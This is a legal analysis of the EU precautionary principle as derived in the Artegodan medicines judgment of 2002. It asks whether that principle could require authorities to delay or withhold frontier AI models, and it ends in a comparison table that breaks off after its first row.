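# Artegodan and the Case for a Precautionary Duty on Frontier AI

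## Precaution, general principles and the release of AI models

The precautionary principle is the rule that scientific uncertainty about a serious risk is not a reason to postpone protective measures. It began in environmental policy, and the European Union (EU) has since applied it to food, chemicals and medicines. Whether it has any bearing on the release of advanced AI models is an open legal question, and no known judgment addresses it.

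Suppose a company plans to release a new model next month. Some qualified researchers think the model would help a small group make a biological weapon. Others think the danger is slight, and nobody can reliably quantify it. No statute requires the company to hold the model back. Could a judge still rule that a public authority must stop the release, or delay it until the evidence is better?

In *Artegodan v Commission*, a dispute over medicines decided in 2002, the EU's lower court drew a general precautionary principle from a treaty clause on environmental policy and held that it also covers public health and safety. Judges might be able to extend the principle further. The judge in the example needs it to impose a duty, not just grant a power. An authority with a power may choose whether to act against an uncertain risk, while one under a precautionary duty breaks the law if it doesn't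 act.

### From Rio to the EU treaties

Bourguignon's *The precautionary principle* (2015), a paper for the European Parliament's research service, recounts that German lawmakers developed the principle in the 1970s while preparing legislation on air pollution. They called it the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or "foresight principle". It reached international law partly through conferences on North Sea pollution. At the 1987 conference, ministers accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before they had "absolutely clear scientific evidence" of a causal link. By 1990 they were ready to act against persistent toxic substances even without scientific evidence to prove the link.

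The best-known wording, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), is milder. It requires states to apply "the precautionary approach" widely, according to their capabilities, to protect the environment. Its rule is that if there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used ..." to postpone "cost-effective" measures against environmental degradation.

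Almost every phrase there limits the rule. The damage has to be serious or irreversible, the measures have to be cost-effective, and the subject is the environment. The words "cost-effective" do not appear in an otherwise near-identical declaration that ministers had adopted at Bergen in 1990. The rule also bars governments only from using incomplete science as a reason to postpone a measure. At least on the wording, a government that postpones the same measure because it has other priorities does not break the rule.

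*The ‘Antechamber’ of Emergencies* (Ferri, 2025) traces how the precautionary principle entered the EU treaties. The Single European Act of 1986 gave the European Community, the EU's forerunner, an article on the environment that did not mention precaution. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 added the principle to that article, and later treaties renumbered the article without changing its core. It was Article 174(2) of the EC Treaty when the court decided *Artegodan*, and it is now Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

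Under the consolidated text (European Union, 2012), environmental policy "shall aim at a high level of protection" and "shall be based on the precautionary principle", as well as on the principles of preventive action, correction of damage at its source, and payment by the polluter. Article 191(3) obliges the EU to take account of the available scientific data and of the potential benefits and costs "of action or lack of action".

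Article 191 does not define precaution. Its precaution clause governs "Union policy on the environment", so it is addressed to the people who make that policy and puts no obligation on companies. Anyone who wants to apply it to AI has to show that AI falls within environmental policy. The text offers one limited basis for this, since Article 191(1) includes the protection of human health among the aims of that policy.

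### Three versions of the principle

People can mean different things by the precautionary principle. Bourguignon sorts the interpretations into minimal, median and maximal, and most of the argument about AI depends on the differences between them.

The mildest version of the precautionary principle, found in the Rio Declaration, says that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. Wiener (2003), comparing American and European risk regulation in *Whose Precaution After All*, calls this kind of wording unobjectionable but not very helpful. Wiener points out that every decision is made without full scientific certainty, and that the wording leaves open which action to take given the risks and the costs.

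In the middle version, uncertainty permits action, so an authority may restrict a product before anyone has proved that it causes harm. The EU's highest court took this line in 1998, when it upheld an emergency ban on exports of British beef during the "mad cow" crisis. Scientists were not then certain whether the disease could pass to people. The court held that the EU institutions "may take protective measures" without waiting for the danger to become fully apparent. The word "may" matters because the ruling concerned what the authority was allowed to do. It had already acted, and the British government was complaining that it had gone too far.

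The strictest version of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty requires action, or that it shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to go ahead. Wiener cites the Wingspread Statement of 1998, which requires the proponent of an activity to demonstrate that health and the environment will be safe. The harshness of this requirement depends on the standard of proof. Wiener argues that requiring proof of "no harm" would ban everything, including medicine, and that even precautionary regulation would fail the test, because it can create new risks while reducing old ones. A softer standard, such as acceptable risk, makes the requirement much more ordinary. American law required safety review of new drugs before sale long before anyone spoke of a precautionary principle.

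The strict version combines a duty to act with a reversed burden of proof, but a court could recognise one without the other. A legislature can make drug companies prove safety without giving judges a general power to order regulators to act. A regulator could also have a duty to act while still having to gather the evidence itself. The imagined claim about the AI model depends on the duty, though a reversed burden would make it easier to win.

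In the example, the mild version would stop the authority from using incomplete science to justify doing nothing. The middle version would allow it to order a delay, and only the strict version would require it to. Bourguignon reports that most experts do not read the principle as calling for any specific measure, such as a ban or a reversal of the burden of proof. This is an obstacle for anyone who wants a court to order such a measure.

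### The Commission's 2000 Communication

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is the fullest official account of how precaution is supposed to work. The Commission is the EU's executive and drafts its legislation. It wrote the document because the member states' ministers requested it and also, according to Ferri, because the Community had just lost a World Trade Organization dispute over its ban on hormone-treated beef.

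For the Commission, recourse to precaution requires that someone has identified potentially negative effects of a phenomenon, product or process, and that a scientific evaluation cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty because the data are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise. Before acting, the authority should attempt all the usual steps of a risk assessment: identify the hazard, describe its severity, estimate who is exposed to it, and combine these into an estimate of the risk. Neither gaps in this assessment nor the lack of a numerical probability justifies inaction. The authority should also take due account of a minority scientific view, provided that the minority is credible and has a recognised reputation. This would matter a good deal for AI, where experts disagree widely about the gravest risks.

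The feared effects must also be inconsistent with the level of protection that the Community has chosen. The Commission regards that choice as "eminently political". By extension, a court that wanted to impose a duty on an AI regulator would have to identify a level of protection that had already been chosen, or set one itself.

Once an authority decides to act, its measure has to meet several tests.

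| Test | What the Commission expects | What it might mean for an AI model (by extension) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | The measure fits the chosen level of protection and does not aim at zero risk; milder alternatives come first if they protect equally well | Restricted access before a full ban, if restricted access would be enough |
| Non-discrimination | Comparable situations get the same treatment unless there are objective grounds to differ | The same rule for equally capable models, whatever country they come from |
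| Consistency | The measure resembles those already taken in similar fields | A comparison with the treatment of other dangerous technologies |
| Costs and benefits | The authority compares action with inaction, in the short and long term, and not only in money | The lost benefits of a delayed model count, and so does the harm from an early release |
| Review | The measure lasts while the science is inconclusive and the risk too high, and changes with new data | A delay tied to further testing and open to revision |

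The Commission accepts that a total ban is sometimes disproportionate and sometimes the only possible response. It also gives health more weight than economic considerations.

The Communication mostly favours a power to take precautions over a duty to take them. The Commission writes that decision-makers who face an unacceptable risk, scientific uncertainty and public concern "have a duty to find answers", but the answer may be a research programme, a public warning or nothing at all: "The decision to do nothing may be a response in its own right." Where products such as drugs and pesticides need prior authorisation, meaning an authority's approval before sale, the legislature has already put the burden of proof on the producer. For other products, an authority may shift the burden case by case, but the Commission refuses to make that a general rule.

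The guidelines in the Commission's Communication do not bind courts. The Commission describes them as general guidance that does not modify the treaty or legislation, and it leaves it to decision-makers "and ultimately the courts" to flesh out the principle. Bourguignon also cites commentators who think that the Communication covers only the authorisation of new products on the EU market and does not settle the hardest question, which is how much risk is acceptable.

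The Council, where ministers of the member states meet, endorsed the broad lines of the Communication in a resolution that accompanied the Nice summit of December 2000. In the text that Agence Europe printed, the ministers treat precaution as a matter for public authorities in the Community institutions and the member states. They want the scientists who assess a risk to be functionally separate from the officials who manage it, and risk assessments to report minority opinions. They also state that the principle applies to human, animal and plant health as well as the environment.

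In the same resolution, the ministers thought it might be useful to examine whether to write the principle into the treaty's provisions on health and consumer protection too. Lawyers on either side of the AI question could use this passage. It can be read as a wish to clarify the text because the ministers thought the principle already applied there, or as an admission that the treaty did not yet go that far. The treaty's express reference to precaution is still in the environment title.

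### General principles and the two EU courts

A general principle of EU law is an unwritten norm that ranks with the treaties, above ordinary legislation. Judges use these principles to interpret EU legislation and decisions and to fill gaps in them, and they can strike down an act that conflicts with one. Examples include proportionality, legal certainty and equal treatment.

Fundamental rights show how much can develop from general principles recognised by judges. The founding treaties did not protect these rights. The EU's highest court began to recognise them as general principles in 1969, in a case about a scheme to supply cheap butter to people on welfare, and a written charter followed only decades later. In theory, judges find general principles in existing law rather than create them, but lawyers dispute when judges may legitimately find one in a text about something narrower.

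There is now little doubt about the status of precaution in EU law, unlike in international law. Ferri describes it as a general principle but adds that some of its structural aspects are still unclear. The remaining uncertainty is about how far the principle extends and what it requires. Courts mostly use general principles to review decisions that authorities have already made. Using one to make an authority act where it has chosen not to, or where no legislation gives it the task, is a bigger step.

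Two courts would be involved, the General Court and, above it, the Court of Justice. The General Court, called the Court of First Instance until December 2009, decided *Artegodan*. Under Article 256 of the treaty, it hears most direct actions against EU institutions first, and the losing side may appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law only. The Court of Justice does not have to follow the General Court's view of the law, so a broad statement of principle from the General Court carries less weight until the Court of Justice adopts it.

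The General Court hears claims to annul a decision and claims that an institution has unlawfully failed to act, according to Max-EuP 2012's encyclopedia entry *General Court of the European Union (GC)*. An annulled decision is treated as if it had never existed, and the institution has to deal with the consequences, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *About the General Court*. A dispute over an AI model could in principle take either form. If an EU body ordered a delay and the developer sued, the body would cite precaution in its defence and would need to show only that it had the power to order the delay. If the body did nothing and somebody else sued, the claimant would have to show that the body had a duty to act.

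### Delaying or withholding a frontier model

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks for a user. Deployment means making such a model available to users outside the developer, in full or in stages. A developer might start with a few outside testers, then add business customers and later the public, while running the model on its own servers throughout. Or it might publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy.

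An authority could intervene at any of these stages. It could order the developer to wait for further tests, to limit access to a small group, to disable some abilities until safeguards improve, or to withhold the model from outside users altogether. It might also act after release. *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary of the Communication on EUR-Lex, gives stopping distribution and ordering a product off the market as examples of what precaution can justify. A withdrawal order could work for a model on the developer's own servers, but mostly not for published weights, because nobody can recall the copies. In 2000, the Commission similarly argued that authorities can reduce the risks from slow-acting hazards only at the time of exposure.

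Even a complete ban on deployment would leave some risks. The developer could keep using the model internally, and somebody could steal it.

Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, note that drug companies run their own trials, but a public agency must approve a drug before it is sold. If the evidence is unclear, the drug stays off the market until the company produces more. In digital regulation, companies largely assess their own risks, and public authorities typically step in only after harm or a breach of the rules. Vargas and De Gregorio find elements of precaution in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 statute on artificial intelligence, but no formal use of the precautionary principle in EU digital policy over the past decade. AI models have no general approval stage like the one for drugs, so an authority that wants to delay a release has to act first.

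Vargas and De Gregorio partly attribute the difference to the nature of the risks. Bias, misinformation and loss of privacy are hard to measure the way a toxicologist measures a dose, and assessing them requires judgments about fairness and rights. That explanation seems right for those harms, but it fits less well with the fear in the opening example, that a model might help someone make a weapon that kills people. That is a fairly traditional risk to health and safety, even if the methods for measuring it are new and experts dispute the results.

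## What the court decided in Artegodan

The drugs in *Artegodan* were appetite suppressants that doctors in several member states had prescribed for obesity for many years. According to the judgment of the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) in *Artegodan v Commission* (2002), they act on the central nervous system and make people feel full sooner. Sixteen companies brought the eight joined cases. Their products each contained one of five amphetamine-like substances, including amfepramone, which the German firm Artegodan sold as Tenuate Retard.

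### From the 1996 decision to the withdrawal

In May 1995 Germany referred the drugs to the Committee for Proprietary Medicinal Products, the scientific committee that advised the Commission on medicines. German regulators suspected the drugs of causing primary pulmonary hypertension, a form of high blood pressure in the lungs that is usually fatal. In February 1996 the committee's rapporteur reported that the drugs, combined with a diet, led to a weight loss of 3 to 4 kilograms, and that doctors often prescribed them for cosmetic reasons to young women "who are not really obese". He recommended restrictions but thought the drugs had a place in treating severe obesity, because no other medicine for it was available.

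The committee took much the same view in July 1996. It accepted that an international study had proven a causal link between appetite suppressants and the lung disease. It also accepted that nobody had established long-term efficacy and that patients regained the weight as soon as they stopped treatment. It still found the benefit/risk balance favourable, provided the official product information changed. A favourable balance means that the expected benefits outweigh the known and suspected harms.

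On 9 December 1996 the Commission told the member states to make those changes. The drugs stayed on the market for patients with a body mass index of 30 or more whom diet alone had not helped. Treatment was to last four to six weeks and never more than three months. The new text warned of the lung disease and said that trials had shown only short-term weight loss.

A second scare began in November 1997, when Belgium reported heart-valve disorders in patients who had taken another appetite suppressant, fenfluramine, alone or with amfepramone and phentermine, two of the drugs in the case. The committee's experts examined amfepramone on its own and reported in mid-1998 that they had found no evidence linking it to valve disease and no change in its benefits.

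The test of efficacy did change. In June 1998 new committee guidance on trials of weight-control drugs took effect. Over the following year the committee came to regard an obesity drug as effective only if it produced a significant weight loss that lasted at least a year. Drugs that patients could take for only three months had little chance of meeting that standard. The companies pointed to a 12-month study of amfepramone, but only 29 patients in it were on the drug, and a quarter of the participants dropped out.

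In its final opinions of 31 August 1999, the committee recommended withdrawal on the ground that the drugs lacked benefit. The evidence of harm had, if anything, become weaker since 1996. The committee now considered the international study inconclusive about amphetamine-like drugs, and wrote that the data could neither support nor refute an increased risk of lung disease from amfepramone. Professors Garattini and de Andres-Trelles, who reviewed the companies' appeal within the committee, reasoned that very high risks are acceptable when the benefits compensate for them, but that a near-trivial benefit cannot justify any potentially important risk.

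Four members dissented. They saw no significant new safety concern. They wanted the authorisations suspended rather than withdrawn, and the drugs tested in trials lasting more than a year. The companies had just offered to run further trials.

The Commission followed the majority. On 9 March 2000 it adopted three decisions ordering the member states to withdraw the authorisations within 30 days. The president of the Court of First Instance suspended the orders for the companies that sued. The Court of Justice lifted those suspensions in 2001 and 2002, so national authorities had withdrawn or suspended the drugs by the time of the judgment.

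### The Commission had no power to act

On 26 November 2002, the court annulled the three decisions as far as they concerned the companies' products. Its main reason had little to do with whether the drugs were safe or useful.

The Commission had relied on a provision that let it order the withdrawal of medicines that had passed through the European system of mutual recognition, in which member states accept one another's approvals. The appetite suppressants had only national authorisations, but the Commission argued that its 1996 decision had harmonised these and so brought them into the European system. It also argued that reading the provision broadly would protect public health and prevent national regulators from making different decisions.

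The court disagreed. The 1996 procedure was optional and consultative, and a member state does not give up its power to decide by asking a committee for advice. The Community could act only within the powers the treaty conferred on it, a rule then in Article 5 of the EC Treaty and now in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union. The decisions therefore had "no legal basis" (paragraph 155).

The court did not mention precaution in this part of the judgment. In *Artegodan*, a serious health concern did not create a power that the legislation had not given. Anyone who wants an EU body to delay an AI model should likewise expect judges to ask first which legislation gives that body the power to do so.

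### From the environmental clause to a general principle

The Commission's lack of power was enough to decide the case, but the court added in paragraph 156 that the decisions would have broken Article 11 of Directive 65/65 even if the Commission had possessed the power to make them. Article 11 set the conditions for withdrawing a medicine. Authorities "shall suspend or revoke" an authorisation if the medicine proves harmful in normal use, if it lacks therapeutic efficacy, or if its composition is not as declared.

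The court interpreted these conditions in light of the established principle that protecting public health takes precedence over economic considerations. It drew several consequences for medicines, including that authorities must apply the rules of evidence in accordance with the precautionary principle. The court said the Commission had relied on the precautionary principle only implicitly, but it still explained where the principle came from. Its argument, in paragraphs 182 to 184, runs as follows.

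1. Article 174(2) of the EC Treaty makes the precautionary principle binding in environmental policy.
2. Article 174(1) includes the protection of human health among the aims of environmental policy.
3. Other treaty provisions call for a high level of protection of health, consumers and the environment, and some of them extend environmental and health requirements to all Community policies. The precautionary principle is meant to ensure that level of protection, so it applies in all the Community's spheres of activity.
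4. The institutions are responsible for public health, safety and the environment in everything they do. The precautionary principle is therefore an autonomous general principle that stems from these provisions together.

The treaty articles have since been renumbered, and the content of one has changed. They are now in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

| EC Treaty in 2002 | What the court took from it | Present article |
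|---|---|---|
| Article 174(1) | Environmental policy aims to protect human health | Article 191(1) |
| Article 174(2) | Environmental policy aims at a high level of protection and rests on precaution | Article 191(2) |
| Article 3(p) | The Community contributes to a high level of health protection | No exact successor; in substance Article 6(a) |
| Article 6 | Environmental protection requirements form part of all policies | Article 11 |
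| Article 152(1) | A high level of health protection forms part of all policies | Article 168(1) |
| Article 153 | The Community aims at a high level of consumer protection | Article 169 |

The loss of Article 3(p) weakens the argument only slightly. Article 6(a) merely lists human health among the fields in which the EU may support the member states, but Article 168(1) still requires a high level of health protection in all EU policies.

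The environmental clause was clearly binding, since Article 174(2) said that environmental policy "shall be based on" precaution. The text also plainly refers to human health, but this is weaker support for the argument, because health appears there as an aim of environmental policy. That aim naturally covers people who breathe polluted air or drink contaminated water, but a diet pill does not reach patients through the environment. The court didn't claim that medicines policy was a kind of environmental policy, so it needed another way to connect the two.

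The court used the provisions on a high level of protection, and this is the hardest part of the argument to assess. As BMUV, Germany's environment ministry, summarises Article 6, environmental requirements must be part of other policies "in particular with a view to promoting sustainable development". That is a good reason to apply precaution in farm policy when a pesticide may harm rivers, but it does not explain why precaution should govern a medicine whose only likely victim is the patient. Article 152(1) does cover that patient, but it does not mention precaution.

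The court seems to have assumed that an authority cannot ensure a high level of protection if it has to wait for proof of harm. This is plausible, because proof that a medicine is harmful often consists of patients who have already fallen ill. The idea was also familiar by 2002. European Sources Online's *The precautionary principle, April 2000* (2000), a guide to the Commission's Communication, called the principle "clearly capable of being applied more widely" than to the environment, and named food safety, consumer protection and public health among the possible areas. The ministers' resolution that Agence Europe printed had not confined the principle to the environment either.

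The court did not address a textual objection. Article 174(2) required environmental policy to aim at a high level of protection and, separately, to rest on the precautionary principle. If the first requirement already included the second, the drafters had no need to write both. On this reading, the health article requires a high level of protection but does not specify how to achieve it.

Even if the assumption is right, it supports a power to act better than a duty to act. To protect people well, an authority must be free to act before the proof is complete, but it doesn't follow that it must act on every uncertain risk.

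The court also changes its wording without explanation. Paragraph 183 refers to "consumer safety", which fits the treaty article on consumers, while paragraph 184 refers only to "safety". The difference did not affect the outcome of a dispute over medicines, but it might matter if somebody used an AI model to build a weapon, because the victims would not be consumers of the model. A claimant could avoid this difficulty by relying on public health.

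The court called the principle "autonomous", meaning that it no longer depends on the environmental article. No step in the reasoning depends on any feature of medicines either, which makes it attractive to people who want to apply it to a new technology. But the principle covers only the Community's "spheres of activity", and it is addressed to "the competent authorities", so it presupposes that some authority already has the task.

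### A duty and a discretion

Paragraph 184 defines precaution as a principle "requiring the competent authorities to take appropriate measures to prevent specific potential risks". On its face, this is a precautionary duty. The authority must put health, safety and the environment before economic interests, and it must act even if the risk is only potential.

The next two paragraphs are more permissive. Paragraph 185 cites "settled case-law" that the institutions "may take precautionary measures" while a risk is still uncertain. The court relied on two 1998 judgments, one about British beef and the other about a cosmetic product. It added that before judges recognised the principle openly, they had applied it implicitly when reviewing proportionality, the requirement that a measure be suitable, go no further than necessary and not impose excessive burdens. The principle therefore had roots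 in case law as well as in the treaty, but that case law concerned a power to act.

The court said in paragraph 186 that whether an authority takes precautions under uncertainty depends "as a general rule" on the level of protection it has chosen at its discretion. That choice must respect proportionality, non-discrimination and the priority of health over economic interests.

These passages can be reconciled if an authority first chooses, within those limits, how much risk to accept, and must then take appropriate measures against any risk above that level. On this reading, the authority has a real duty but largely decides when it arises. A stricter reading would start from the definition in paragraph 184 and give the authority discretion only over which measures to take. The court did not have to choose between these readings, because the companies were complaining that the authority had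 done too much.

### Who has to prove what

The court then turned to evidence. Medicines need prior authorisation, and the burden of proof changes when the approval arrives.

| Stage | Rule in the judgment |
|---|---|
| Application for approval | The company proves that the medicine works and is safe, mainly through trials |
| The five years of an authorisation | The company normally has nothing more to prove; the authority has to show a ground for suspending, changing or withdrawing the authorisation |
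| Renewal after five years | The authority assesses the medicine from data on side effects and other relevant information |
| Emergency | The authority may suspend the authorisation |

An approved medicine is presumed to have benefits that outweigh its risks, except in the exceptional cases where an authority approves it on condition that the company carries out further studies. The court justified the presumption on the grounds that the company had already supplied proof and that the authorisation lasts only five years. It also pointed out that patients lose out when a medicine is withdrawn, because doctors have fewer treatments to choose from (paragraph 195). Health considerations can therefore count against a precautionary withdrawal.

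The court rejected the companies' argument that the authority had to establish harm or lack of efficacy beyond doubt. The authority needs "solid and convincing evidence" that may reasonably raise doubts about a medicine's safety or efficacy, even if scientific uncertainty remains (paragraph 192). It does not have to prove that the medicine is harmful.

Suppose a well-run study finds more heart attacks among patients on a drug but cannot exclude other causes. The study has not proved that the drug is dangerous, but it may still be solid evidence of a reasonable doubt, and the authority may be able to act on it. A regulator who says only that nobody has ruled out heart attacks has no such evidence. The court insisted that acting on reasonable doubts does not reverse the burden of proof (paragraph 191).

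The court applied the distinction to the appetite suppressants. The committee had written that it could not rule out heart-valve disorders from amfepramone and phentermine. The court took this to mean only that no evidence could show the absence of a risk. The committee had acknowledged in its conclusions that there was no solid evidence of an increased risk.

Paragraph 192 also contains the clearest statement of a duty. It says precaution "requires" an authority to suspend or withdraw a medicine when new data raise serious doubts about its safety or efficacy and those doubts lead to an unfavourable benefit/risk balance. The Court of First Instance's press release omits the second condition, but the full judgment is the authoritative text.

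This statutory duty came from Article 11, which already obliged authorities to withdraw a medicine that met one of its conditions. The precautionary principle lowered the amount of proof needed to trigger that duty. Anyone who wants a similar duty for AI has to find a comparable obligation in legislation, or argue that the principle can create one by itself, which the court did not decide in *Artegodan*. Whether the evidence about AI models would meet the same standard is a separate question.

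### Why a new medical consensus was not enough

The court held that doubts about a medicine had to be reasonable and based on new data or information. It took the second requirement from the legislation, which referred to "the progress of scientific knowledge" and "new discoveries", and from the presumption in favour of an approved medicine. It allowed an exception if an authority acknowledged in detail that its earlier assessment had been wrong.

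The Commission could not use the exception, because it maintained that it had been right to keep the drugs on the market in 1996 and admitted that the scientific data on their therapeutic effects had not changed since. The committee approved the drugs in 1996 even though it knew that patients regained weight and that long-term efficacy was unproven, and in 1999 it reached the opposite conclusion from the same facts.

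The Commission argued that the new element was a consensus among doctors that obesity is a chronic condition and that a useful treatment must work long term. It compared the drugs to streptomycin, which may still act against tuberculosis bacteria but which doctors no longer use for the disease because they have other medicines. The argument had some merit, because a treatment can become obsolete without any new study of it.

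The comparison would have been stronger if it had included two newer drugs, orlistat and sibutramine, which had recently reached the market and appeared suitable for longer use. But the committee had assessed each old drug on its own, without comparative studies, and the decisions did not mention the alternatives. Soon afterwards, in March 2002, authorities opened a procedure to withdraw sibutramine on safety grounds.

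In paragraph 211 the court held that a change in a scientific criterion or in good clinical practice, even one based on a medical consensus, can justify withdrawing an authorisation only if the change rests on new scientific data or information. A company that had met the authority's standard therefore could not lose its authorisation mid-term merely because experts had come to prefer a stricter one.

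The court then found that the guidelines did not establish the new criterion anyway. The committee's guidance called for "prolonged and maintained weight loss", but the committee had described the aim in almost the same words in 1996. The passage requiring year-long trials concerned applications for new medicines. British and American guidelines discussed whole treatment programmes, in which drugs only supplemented other measures. A Scottish guideline described a three-month limit on drug treatment as inappropriate, but the question as open to debate.

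This was an unusually close reading for a court that had just said it could not replace the committee's scientific assessment with its own. The court had said it could check only whether the committee had functioned properly, reasoned consistently and drawn a "comprehensible link" between its findings and its conclusions. It also required the committee to explain any significant departure from the expert reports that companies had supplied, and held that this obligation is particularly strict when the science is uncertain. It reviewed the Commission's choice of measure more lightly, for manifest error, misuse of powers or a clear excess of discretion. Judges therefore leave the science to the experts in principle, but they may read the documents closely enough to find that the experts' conclusion does not follow from them.

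Paragraph 211 is no longer a reliable statement of the law. The higher court, the Court of Justice, held in *Artegodan v Commission and Germany* (2012) that a consensus on a new criterion, together with doubts in the medical community about the drug, can justify a withdrawal just as new data can. The case arose from Artegodan's later claim for damages, and the court concluded that the Commission had respected the conditions in Article 11 after all.

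The advocate general, a member of the court who advises it before judgment, had recommended this. Bot (2011), in *Artegodan v Commission and Germany*, argued that years of experience with a medicine can reveal its weaknesses as well as new trials can. Bot also thought the precautionary principle favours giving the authority wide discretion. In its own reasoning, the Court of Justice relied on the priority of public health and did not mention precaution.

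The disagreement matters beyond medicines because experts sometimes change their minds about a risk without a decisive new experiment. Under the 2002 judgment, an authority would have to identify the new information behind the change. The 2012 judgment lets it rely on the change itself if it can document a consensus and point to concrete reasons for a negative assessment. Both judgments interpret a directive on medicines, so neither settles what evidence would suffice in another field.

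### The limits of the judgment as a precedent

The companies won, and the Commission had to pay the costs. The court described precaution as a requirement on public authorities, but it struck down a protective measure. No claimant had asked the court to make a reluctant authority act, so it never had to enforce the duty it described.

The passage on precaution helped to set the standard of proof by which the court judged the Commission. But the Commission lost because it lacked new data, and the court derived the requirement for such data mainly from the directives and the logic of prior authorisation. The court could have annulled the decisions under Article 11 without declaring precaution a general principle of Community law.

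More importantly, the whole discussion of Article 11 was an alternative ground, because the court had already decided the case on the lack of power. A court often adds a second ground so that its result will survive if a higher court rejects the first, and it may reason just as carefully about the second. Later judges can therefore take the passage seriously as the view of five judges who had heard full argument about the withdrawal, but they can't say that the outcome depended on it.

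The Commission appealed on both grounds. In *Commission v Artegodan & Ors*, a full court of fifteen judges at the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 24 July 2003. They gave a shorter explanation of why the Commission lacked the power to act. The judges reasoned that, even on a generous reading of the provision the Commission had used, the 1996 decision had only amended some clinical details in existing national authorisations. Such a partial amendment could not turn them into authorisations granted under the European system.

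In paragraph 52 of its 2003 judgment, the Court of Justice upheld the annulment on that ground alone and found it unnecessary to decide the Commission's other arguments. It therefore neither endorsed nor rejected the derivation of the precautionary principle, although later judgments have supported the principle.

In 2010, in the damages case, the General Court held that the Commission could no longer dispute the breach of Article 11 because its appeal had been dismissed. The Court of Justice corrected this in 2012. Only the finding on the Commission's lack of power had become final, because it was the only one the Court had examined in 2003 and the only one it had needed in order to dismiss the appeal.

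The drug was still on sale some years after the litigation ended. Germany reversed its withdrawal in October 2003, and Artegodan began selling Tenuate Retard again the following month. According to the European Medicines Agency's page *Amfepramone-containing medicinal products*, the Commission issued a new, binding decision on 13 January 2023 that withdrew amfepramone throughout the EU. The agency's reviewers considered two studies of how patients in Germany and Denmark used the drug, along with other data. They found that some patients took it for longer than three months, and that others took it during pregnancy or despite a history of heart disease or psychiatric disorders. The reviewers concluded that the existing restrictions had not worked well enough, and they could not find any others that would.

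## The argument that governments are already obliged to restrict frontier AI

*Artegodan* was a dispute about the powers of European institutions over medicines. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) cite it to support a much broader claim, that every state already has a legal obligation to regulate AI because AI might cause human extinction. They rely on public international law, which governs what states owe to one another and to the people under their authority. If they are right, governments cannot put off regulating AI until they have negotiated a treaty on it.

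### From precaution to a duty to regulate

Druzin and colleagues start by claiming that precaution is a general principle of international law. States first adopted it to protect the environment, and later wrote versions of it into agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. European judges extended it to public health in *Artegodan*. Druzin and colleagues conclude that it now covers dangerous technologies in general. On this view, a government may not use scientific disagreement as a reason to wait, because extinction is serious and irreversible and many AI researchers think that AI could cause it.

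To get from this mild version of precaution to a duty, Druzin and colleagues turn to the right to life. That right forbids states to kill people arbitrarily, but it also obliges them to protect people from other dangers, including those that private companies create. If precaution is part of that obligation, a state must act against a grave threat to life even while scientists disagree about whether the threat is real. Druzin and colleagues would also place the burden of proof on developers and keep AI products off the market until their potential adverse effects are "fully understood".

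The argument is most persuasive on the danger of waiting for proof. In 1991, when the evidence that humans were changing the climate was weaker than it is now, Vanuatu's ambassador Robert van Lierop told climate negotiators that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." A regulator who waits too long to restrict a diet pill can still protect the remaining patients, but if AI caused extinction, no one would be left to act on the proof.

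Druzin and colleagues also respond to the objection that regulation would sacrifice large and fairly certain benefits to avoid a speculative harm. The Rio Declaration calls for "cost-effective" measures, which they take to mean the cheapest way of reaching a goal. On that reading, the goal itself does not have to pass a cost-benefit test. They add that Cass Sunstein, probably the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts that it has "a legitimate place" where people face a possible catastrophe and cannot assign a probability to it.

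They do not specify what the regulation should contain. A duty to regulate could leave a government free to choose reporting rules, inspections or a licensing system, none of which necessarily delays a release. Their proposal on the burden of proof is far more demanding. A government that applied it literally would have to withhold every frontier model, because nobody fully understands the potential effects of any of them.

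### The status of precaution in international law

International law comes mainly from treaties, custom and general principles of law, as there is no international legislature. A practice becomes binding custom when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*.

A general principle of EU law binds the EU's institutions, and its member states when they apply EU law. *Artegodan* is therefore evidence of how one legal order treats precaution, but it cannot by itself create an obligation for the United States or China.

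Many scholars nevertheless think that precaution binds all states. Sirinskiene (2009), in *The Status of Precautionary Principle*, finds enough state practice and *opinio juris* to conclude that the principle has become a general customary rule. *The principles of prevention and precaution in international law* describes how precaution became a new general principle within a decade, which it calls a "meteoric rise".

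International judges have been more cautious. In 2006 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel considered the matter in *Biotech*, a dispute over the European Community's approval of genetically modified products. In the passage that Druzin and colleagues quote, the panel called the legal debate "still ongoing" and said it knew of no authoritative decision by an international court recognising precaution as a general or customary principle.

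That passage is now out of date in one respect, because international judges have since given precaution a definite legal role. The change began with *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion in which a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea explained the obligations of states that sponsor deep seabed mining companies. The mining regulations already made precaution binding, but the chamber held that it is also part of a sponsoring state's general obligation of due diligence, which requires a proper effort to prevent damage. A state fails to meet this obligation if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the scientific evidence is insufficient.

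In an advisory opinion on greenhouse gases, ITLOS (2024) held that states "must apply the precautionary approach" to marine pollution. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea never mentions precaution, but the tribunal found it implicit in the treaty's definition of pollution, which includes potential harmful effects. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, adopted the reasoning about plausible indications in its advisory opinion on climate change. Advisory opinions, unlike judgments, are not binding, but they carry great weight.

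These opinions are the best international authority for Druzin and colleagues' argument. They go beyond the mild version of precaution, because under them a state can break the law by ignoring a plausible risk. But in each case the judges applied precaution to a duty that had another source, much as the court in *Artegodan* applied it to the statutory duty to withdraw harmful or ineffective medicines.

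| Decision | The duty that already existed | The effect of precaution |
|---|---|---|
| *Artegodan*, 2002 | Withdraw a medicine that is harmful or does not work | Serious doubts, backed by solid evidence, can be enough |
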